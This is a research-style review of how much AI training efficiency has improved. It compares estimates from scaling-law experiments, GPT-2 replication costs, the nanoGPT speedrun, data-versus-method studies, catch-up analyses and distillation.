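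Most of the other changes barely affected the exponent, so their gains should stay roughly constant as budgets grow, at least within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. The retro and modern Transformers had nearly the same exponent, and so did Transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

A developer with more compute can train a bigger model or train on more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of the extra compute for a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

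According to Gundlach and colleagues, later research traced the earlier recommendation to several problems. Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, had not counted the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and had kept the warm-up, an initial period with a low learning rate, the same length for every run.

A poor split of computation between model size and data wastes a larger share of it as the total grows. Suppose that the errors from limited parameters and limited data start out equal and both shrink with an exponent of 0.35. With 100 times as much computation, an even split makes both the model and the dataset 10 times as large. A rule that favours the model might make it 32 times as large and the dataset only 3.2 times. An even split would reach the same loss as that rule with 64 times the original computation instead of 100, a gain of 1.6. If computation grows 10,000-fold,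 the gain is 5.4, because the error from having too little data accounts for most of the loss under that rule.

Gundlach and colleagues based this calculation on fitted scaling laws and ran no new experiments. They found that the two rules perform most alike at the compute budgets Kaplan and colleagues had tested and diverge at larger ones. The gain is less than tenfold for most budgets up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models, which Epoch AI equates to 8 to 16 months of progress.

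### Accounting for 3,360 of the 22,000

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the gain over an LSTM was 3,360-fold. The separate gains multiply in this calculation, so the table gives each one's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

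| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold a year for a halving time of 8 months.

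Ho and colleagues found a much smaller gain from the Transformer, 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). Their equation let the Transformer reduce loss only by a fixed percentage, so its advantage could hardly grow with the compute budget. Because compute budgets rose almost every year, a growing advantage would look like steady yearly progress. The equation's time term may therefore include much of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer.

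The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements could explain it, but so could a different choice of compute budget. Ho and colleagues put the largest training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thousand times the budget in the table. If the measured exponents hold at that scale, the Transformer's gain would grow by another factor of 7 to 15, depending on which method's budget one starts from.

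### Progress relative to a reference method

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but 4.2 times as much computation as the year before. Computation for notable models has grown at about that rate, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The efficiency gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so this comparison shows no progress in methods. The gain over an LSTM rises by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as computation grows.

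The 63% figure has not changed since the first version of the paper, although the totals have. The exponents in the current version imply about 50% a year if the LSTM's budget grows at that rate, or about 75% if the Transformer's does. In either case, measuring progress only against the LSTM would show rapid improvement even in years without new ideas.

The estimate of zero yearly progress assumes that the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant 2-fold. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two papers that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Both papers also found that the gain grows with computation. If so, these models would also show some yearly progress relative to ordinary Transformers.

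Forethought also estimates the gain if training budgets had not grown. Using the first version's figures, it finds a gain of 21,400 by 2025 with growing budgets, but only 155 at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time would be about 13 months instead of 7. Both gains would probably be smaller with the current exponents, but forecasters would still overestimate progress if they applied a rate measured while budgets were growing to a future in which they stop growing, unless new methods make up the difference.

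The effect is easier to handle in a forecast that assumes budgets will keep growing. In terms of the old method, the effective compute of a Transformer run is proportional to C^(β/α), or C^1.39, where C is physical computation, so its logarithm grows 1.39 times as fast as the logarithm of C. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models progress in methods and data as a single constant multiplier, similarly points out that changing the exponent is equivalent to multiplying one of the growth rates in its model, so it would not alter the results.

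### Small runs and long extrapolations

Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and their largest LSTM had 11 million. At 40 tokens per parameter, the Transformer run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 3,360-fold gain therefore depends on the fitted curves staying straight, on a logarithmic scale, up to more than 50,000 times that much compute. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives total gains from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes the 22,000-fold estimate.

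The ablations compared even weaker models, at a loss of 5.3, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. Components that hardly matter at that level could matter more in a capable model.

Small errors in the exponents also change the estimated gain substantially. Gundlach and colleagues cite another study that used the same tokeniser and found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers. If the Transformer's exponent were 0.106 instead of 0.093 and the LSTM's stayed the same, a million-fold increase in the LSTM's budget would multiply the gain by about 160 instead of 48. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, which used a different tokeniser and different data, gave an exponent of 0.154.

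The LSTM's curve is probably the less reliable of the two. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, reduced one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so better settings at larger sizes might narrow the gap with Transformers. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer text, where an LSTM has to fit more into its summary.

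Benchmark scores from newer models have not settled whether efficiency gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from such scores, but it included too few starting models of different sizes to test this.

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their measured gains leave out any improvement in data quality. Better data could improve efficiency by a constant factor or change the scaling exponents, in which case its value would depend on the compute budget too.

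## Retraining GPT-2 at a fraction of its original cost

A more direct way to measure progress is to retrain an old model with current methods and compare the costs. Researchers often choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, because its largest version has only about 1.5 billion parameters. The original run cost about $43,000 at 2019 rental prices. By March 2026, training a model with the same average test score cost about $40.

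Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made two well-known replications of GPT-2. The first, in 2024, cost $672. For the second, he released *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a complete training program that anyone can improve, along with a list of the fastest runs.

| Run | Date | H100-hours | Cost | Saving over 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 2019 | None (TPU v3) | $43,000 | |
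| Karpathy's first replication | 2024 | About 195 | $672 | 64× |
| nanochat, first listed run | January 2026 | 24 | $73 | 590× |
| nanochat, new dataset | 4 March 2026 | 16 | $48 | 890× |
| nanochat, later record | 14 March 2026 | 13 | $40 | 1,090× |

The 2019 figure is Karpathy's estimate, quoted in Willison (2026), not OpenAI's actual bill. He assumed 32 TPU v3 units running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The nanochat costs assume $24 an hour for a server with eight H100s. The last row comes from RepoPilot, an automated summary of the code, which lists a run of 1.65 hours. That may no longer be the record, since CLS (2026) claimed a new one in June.

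The two replications match GPT-2 on different tests. The 2024 model matched it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The nanochat models have to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. The comparison is therefore inexact, but nanochat's first listed run needed an eighth of the chip time of the 2024 replication on the same type of chip, so cheaper hardware cannot explain that part of the saving.

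### Two ways to divide the saving

The rental cost of a training run is

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per dollar × utilisation)

A saving can therefore come from fewer FLOP, cheaper hardware or higher utilisation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes breaks down nanochat's saving of about 600-fold. Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, does the same for the 2024 replication in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). The last column below uses a corrected value for one of Gundlach's inputs.

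| Source of the saving | Byrnes, $43,000 to $73 | Gundlach, $50,000 to $672 | Gundlach, with the H100's dense rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 10× | 5.5× |
| Fewer FLOP | 40× (5× methods, 8× data) | 3× | 3× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 2.25× | 4.5× |
| Product | 600× | 68× | 74× |

Gundlach's utilisation factor is what remains after he accounts for the other two factors, 10 and 3. Dividing $50,000 by both gives about $1,670, which is 2.5 times $672, not 2.25 times. Starting from $43,000 would give 2.1 times.

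The hardware factor contains a larger error. Gundlach compares a TPU v3 unit, at 420 TFLOP/s for $8 an hour, with an H100, at 1,979 TFLOP/s for $3.44 an hour, but 1,979 is the H100's rating with sparsity. Using the dense rating halves the hardware gain to about 5.5 and doubles the remainder to about 4.5.

The threefold reduction in FLOP is partly a guess, because OpenAI did not report how many times GPT-2 passed through its training text. Gundlach assumes ten passes, or about 100 billion tokens, compared with fewer than 30 billion in the replication. Other sources give 12, 20 or 100 passes. He rejects 20 because it would imply that hardware use had become less efficient. With the dense rating, however, 20 passes would still leave a utilisation gain of about 2, so he has no reason to exclude it. He also warns that the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

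In Byrnes's split, only the hardware factor has a source. Epoch AI estimates that FLOP per dollar rises 30% a year, which compounds to 6.3-fold over seven years. The other three factors are guesses, and Byrnes writes that he did not check the split in detail.

Karpathy's figure of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the nanochat run allows a rough check of Byrnes's estimates. GPT-2 would have taken 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP with ten passes over its training data, which is 22 times as much as nanochat, or 45 times as much with twenty passes. If hardware became six times cheaper, the gain from using it better is about 4.4 with ten passes or 2.2 with twenty. Twenty passes would fit Byrnes's factors of 40 for methods and data and 2.5 for hardware use well, but ten would mean that he overestimates the gain from methods and data. This kind of check cannot separate his factor of 5 for methods from his factor of 8 for data.

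### Byrnes's limits on algorithmic progress

The factor of 5 comes from a broader argument by Byrnes. He credits the Transformer and the correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling with large gains, but thinks all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He estimates that mixture-of-experts models contribute 2–3×, several smaller changes to the Transformer less than 1.5×, and methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not test perhaps another 2×. He raised his total from 3–5× to 10× after readers objected to an earlier version.

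He treats engineering for a particular chip and model separately, because the gains from it are limited. A careless first version of a program might leave room for a 20-fold speed-up, but utilisation cannot exceed 100% and numbers cannot be shorter than one bit. He also leaves some important changes out of the total, such as methods that let models handle long texts, because he does not know how to express their value as a saving in computation.

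In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that better methods and more efficient use of hardware were worth about 4-fold a year. On this view, his estimate is far too high. It would give a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, though he may not have meant the rate to apply to the whole period, since he also wrote that progress had probably sped up. Byrnes suspects that the estimate counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, see its utilisation drop from 60% to 40% because the chips are harder to coordinate, and then have its engineers bring it back to 60%. Anyone who counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in methods, and also counts all the new chips at 60% utilisation, has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about it.

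### The nanoGPT speedrun

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), a public contest, provides better records than the GPT-2 replications. The task is to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100s. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants may change almost anything except the text and its order, and must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

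The contest began in May 2024 with a program by Karpathy that took 45 minutes to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The record fell to three minutes by January 2025. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed there until July and then began to fall again. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a run of 81.2 seconds, 33 times as fast as the first.

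Four of the early steps account for almost a fourfold speed-up.

| Change | Time before (minutes) | Time after (minutes) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding of word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.4× |
| Muon optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.3× |
| Several changes to the layers and their starting values | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.5× |
| FlexAttention, a software tool that lets the model skip parts of a long text | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.4× |

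Muon is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The parameters of a layer form a matrix, and so do the adjustments. An ordinary adjustment is often lopsided, with a large effect on how the layer responds to a few patterns of input and little effect on its response to others. Muon makes these effects nearly equal in strength. Mathematicians call the strengths singular values, and computing them exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then uses a few matrix multiplications to change each singular value s to

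3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Muon repeats this step five times. A singular value of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan reports that Muon needs about two-thirds as much training text as Adam, the earlier standard optimizer, and adds less than 2% to the running time.

Later records usually involve much smaller gains. djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training worse. In the one that worked, each part of the model's attention mechanism, which draws information from earlier tokens, learns how much of a redundant signal to remove. This lowered the loss slightly, which let the students cut 30 of 1,440 scheduled training steps and save about 0.7% of the training time. Without the change, the shorter run missed the target.

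### A gain of 1.6 times a year

The speedrun contestants achieved roughly a 30-fold gain in two years, but Gundlach spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year. He treats the first program as roughly equivalent to GPT-2's original method, so the contestants were partly catching up with five years of existing research.

An analysis by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, supports this. It covers the first 77 records, which span a 31-fold speed-up. Contestants sped up training by a factor of 6.7 by importing existing techniques and 3.0 by adapting them, but only 1.6 through ideas that originated in the contest. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, involved an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

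Gundlach also asked two AI programs to estimate the FLOP used in each record run. By their estimates, nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer FLOP, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Jordan's figures for early 2025 are consistent with this. The training text required had fallen 13.7-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, while the training time had fallen 15-fold.

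The factor of 1.1 is a net result, however. Three early records involved sharing Muon's extra work among the chips, upgrading the PyTorch software and using 16-bit numbers for intermediate results. Together they made training 1.3 times as fast. Unless the FLOP estimates are wrong, other changes must have lowered utilisation. The 2024 program was also well tuned for its hardware from the start, so the contest gives little evidence of how much such engineering had saved before then.

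The rate of 1.6-fold a year agrees with earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which imply 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. The 1.58 figure includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which happened before the speedrun's starting point. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.9-fold, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that speedrun contestants found tricks that work only for this contest.

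### Whether the methods work in larger models

Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to work at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. He tested the October 2024 version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. The model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program, a 2.5-fold saving. In the speedrun itself, which uses a smaller model, that month's methods were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's. Some of the advantage may therefore disappear in a model 12 times as large, although the two comparisons use different tests.

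Gundlach likewise finds slightly larger gains in small models. He distinguishes scale-dependent methods, such as the Transformer, from tricks that work only at one size, such as a learning rate tuned for a particular model. He sees no clear sign of a strongly scale-dependent method in the speedrun.

Muon has the best evidence of usefulness at scale. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it. Their choice shows that Muon works in large training runs, but not how much computation it saves there. Measuring that would require large runs with both Muon and a well-tuned AdamW. The 2.5-fold saving at 1.5 billion parameters does not isolate Muon's effect, because the two programs differed in many other ways.

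Methods that would help in a longer run can also fail in a short contest. djdumpling tested four newer optimisers without success. Each keeps a slowly changing average or similar record of past training, which takes more than the available 1,500 steps to become useful. One of them, AdEMAMix, averages over tens of thousands of steps. Starting with short passages and lengthening them made each step faster, but the software had to prepare new code every time the length changed. This took longer than the time saved by the faster steps, though in a run lasting weeks the preparation time would be negligible.

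Nanochat has a stricter rule that addresses part of this problem. Contributors must show that a change works across a range of model sizes, because one setting, the number of layers, determines all the others.

### How much of the progress comes from data

Speedrun contestants must all use the same text, so none of their gain comes from better data, but the nanochat list allows changes to the training data. In March 2026, a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, the largest single improvement on the list up to then. Some of the saving came from stopping closer to the target score, since the earlier model scored 0.2602 on CORE and the new one 0.2571.

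Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, a term he considers misleading. But he thinks methods have recently begun to matter more, and his examples include Muon and new model designs from DeepSeek and Google.

The most direct test is the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 by Dwarkesh Patel and Han. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly documented recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newest was OLMo-2's recipe with UltraFineWeb. They used the same tokeniser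 for every model and adjusted the learning rate and the balance between model size and data. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer training text | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× |

The last row shows that the two gains do not multiply, since their product is 44, about three times the measured joint gain. Patel and Han describe the effects as mostly independent because the sum of a text effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But those scores come from a single budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with one training run per combination, so the result does not justify multiplying the savings in computation.

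Gundlach attributes less of the gain to data and estimates that better text alone contributed about 2- to 4-fold. Karpathy's replications needed a third to a tenth as many tokens as GPT-2 when they used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and probably chose a poor balance between model size and data, and both would have wasted computation even with excellent text.

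Repeated text probably does not explain Patel and Han's larger figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP covers about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText contains about 9 billion, so their oldest combination would not have needed to reuse any text. But their 12-fold gain depends on OLMES, just as Gundlach's estimate depends on HellaSwag.

A model's loss on general web text is lowest when its training text resembles that web text, including its advertisements and casual conversation. Training only on educational pages may raise a model's scores on exam-question benchmarks without improving this loss. Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss on one collection, because that would favour the model whose training text most resembled the collection.

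Two of Patel and Han's results show how much the choice of test matters. Training on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, computer code and medical papers, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests knowledge of ordinary English web pages. At the largest budget, the NeoX model's training recipe led to lower scores than GPT-2's but better predictions of held-out text. Gundlach finds the case for data more convincing on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

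The gains from filtering and from better recipes could both change in larger models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit unusually strongly from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Training a large model takes so much text that strict filtering would mean repeating the same pages dozens of times. Better recipes may yield more than a 3.7-fold gain at scale, because many of them prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and these problems hardly arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

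## Matching earlier frontier models with less training computation

Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less than any leading commercial model required. Repeating such experiments at full size would cost too much, so researchers also estimate progress from models that companies have already released.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls by anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After two years, matching a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10²⁵ FLOP at the lower rate and 3 × 10²² at the higher one. A law that applies only above a set amount of training computation would stop covering equally capable models much sooner at the higher rate.

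### The least computation that reaches a given score

One method fixes a level of ability. The researcher finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less computation than any before. A straight line through these record-holders, on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall. With only two models, the calculation is

yearly gain = (earlier computation ÷ later computation)^(12 ÷ months between them)

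Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much training computation as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and scored higher, so the gain is at least 10^(12 ÷ 7.5), or about 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and it costs more per answer even though it is smaller, so higher inference costs offset part of the savings in training.

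Comparing two models released close together can give almost any annual rate of efficiency gain. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), reports an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training computation for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek caught up within months, and this tenfold saving implies a gain of 100-fold a year if the delay is counted as six months, or 1,000-fold if it is counted as four. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computation, which would be a gain of 240 million-fold a year.

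Ho also compares two OpenAI models released about five years apart, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. They took about the same training computation, but the newer one scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI uses the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate that the same improvement would have taken 2 to 5 times more computation each year, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times more in total. The newer model also reasons before it answers, so this comparison too counts some extra inference as a saving in training.

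### MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Scher applied the fixed-ability method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took computation estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index, and the table shows seven of the twelve lines.

| Score reached | First model | Record-holders | Yearly fall in computation |
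|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | March 2023 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | January 2025 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | January 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | August 2025 | 2 | 2× |

The median of all the lines is 16-fold a year. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on those Scher trusted more, gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

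One reader objected that the result depended largely on two inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the first model on the 25-point line, and xAI's Grok 3 is the first on the 45-point line. Many people in the field think their developers used a lot of computation to make up for weaker methods. An inefficient first model makes later models look like a bigger advance than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed 45 points about a week after Grok 3 with a much lower estimate of training computation, a difference too large to come from one week's improvement in methods.

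Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The lines at 30, 35 and 40 points, which never included either model, fall by 16- to 26-fold a year. The critic accepted that these two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because the lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

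The method always picks the model with the lowest estimated computation, so it tends to keep estimates that are far too low and drop those that are far too high. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because a few database entries were wrong. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers tuned them for these tests or because test questions leaked into their training text.

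Scher's overall estimate is that the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. He and his critic both forecast the least computation that would be needed, a year after the September 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to match that model, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher expected a 20-fold fall and the critic a 13-fold one, so they disagreed more about the method than about the rate.

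### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

A single test rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

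score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The researchers left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks so that there would be enough of these links.

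To fix the scale's zero and unit, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Harder tests separate the two models more clearly. The ability of the best available model rose by 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

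To find out how much of that rise came from software, the researchers assumed that

ability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much computation helps, and b measures the quality of methods and data. The estimate of k uses twelve Llama models in three families, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. The average k was 0.168, so multiplying computation by ten adds about 0.39 to ability. Among the most able models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For ability to stay the same, k × ln(training computation) has to fall by 0.297 each year, which means dividing computation by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

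| Llama family | k | Yearly gain, following the most able models | Yearly gain, following the models with the highest b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |
| Average | 0.168 | 6× (1 to 50) | 9× (3 to 40) |

The ranges in the first three rows are 95% intervals, and those in the last row span the three families. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If extra computation helps only a little, better methods and data must explain more of the rise in ability. The researchers are suspicious of the low value for Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

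Other ways of fitting the same data give quite different estimates. Estimating k from all models instead of from families lowers the yearly gain for the most able models to 2.7-fold. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more computation and better methods. A regression that estimates the effects of computation and release date together gives 20-fold, but the two effects are hard to separate for the same reason. The researchers also found gains of 2- to 400-fold with the fixed-ability method, with a median of about 10.

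All the estimates that use k assume that it stays the same over time, so a better method saves the same share of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that the share depends on the size of the run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats those experiments as conclusive, which is too strong given how small the models were. It also describes an extreme alternative, in which better methods help only up to a limit set by the amount of training computation. In that case, ability would eventually stop rising if computation stopped growing, even if methods kept improving.

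### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a follower's student model may learn from the probabilities that a stronger teacher model gives to every possible next token. These contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. More often, the student trains on text the teacher generates, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Text that a model generates for training is called synthetic data.

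DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher model, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the computation used to train BERT.

That figure leaves out the computation used to train BERT. Including all of it would raise DistilBERT's total to 103% of BERT's, eliminating the saving. If it were divided equally among ten such students, each one's total would be 13%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) gives separate recipes for dividing computation between teacher and student, depending on whether the teacher already exists.

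There is good reason to leave out the computation used to train a distilled model's teacher when measuring catch-up, because the aim is to measure what a follower needs now, and someone else has already trained the teacher. Scher includes distilled models for this reason. Rosetta Stone excludes them from its main estimate, which is meant to measure what computation achieves at the frontier, although including them changed the yearly gain only from 6-fold to 5-fold. Developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation or how much synthetic data they generated, so neither approach can cleanly separate distilled models from others.

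The savings from distillation depend on the test. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which scored as follows on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
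| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score in mathematics, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining computation needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. For a broad range of abilities, Ho thinks a several-fold saving is plausible but doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computation.

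Followers also save on research by copying known methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Both kinds of saving depend on access to leading companies' models and methods. A company can restrict who uses its best model, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that catch-up could slow substantially if companies manage to keep their innovations secret.

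### The gap between catching up and leading

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress with the same data. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their equation splits each score into four parts:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computation) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

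The period effect represents progress that all developers share. The equation allows for some developers having better methods than others, unlike Ho and colleagues' earlier equation, which gave the 8-month halving time.

| Measure | Total gain | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress shared by all developers | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Least computation for a score of 15%, ten major developers | 50× | 6× |
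| Least computation for a score of 15%, all developers | Nearly 8,000× | 60× |

The yearly figures are calculated from the totals. The first is based on an assumed gap of about 19 months between the midpoints of the earliest and last periods. The other two spread the gain over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, so they are too low if the models that needed the least training computation came out before the data ended.

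Among major developers, the computation needed for a fixed score fell nearly twice as fast each year as shared progress alone would explain. The gap is much larger across all developers, partly because that measure counts only the model that reaches the score with the least computation. After adjusting for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's were about 60 times as efficient and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data, which may suit them to exam-style tests such as MMLU-Pro.

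Most of the improvement at the frontier came from training computation, which grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the data. In the equation, that growth adds 0.79 × log₁₀(5,000), or 2.9, while the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress adds 0.7. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to computation.

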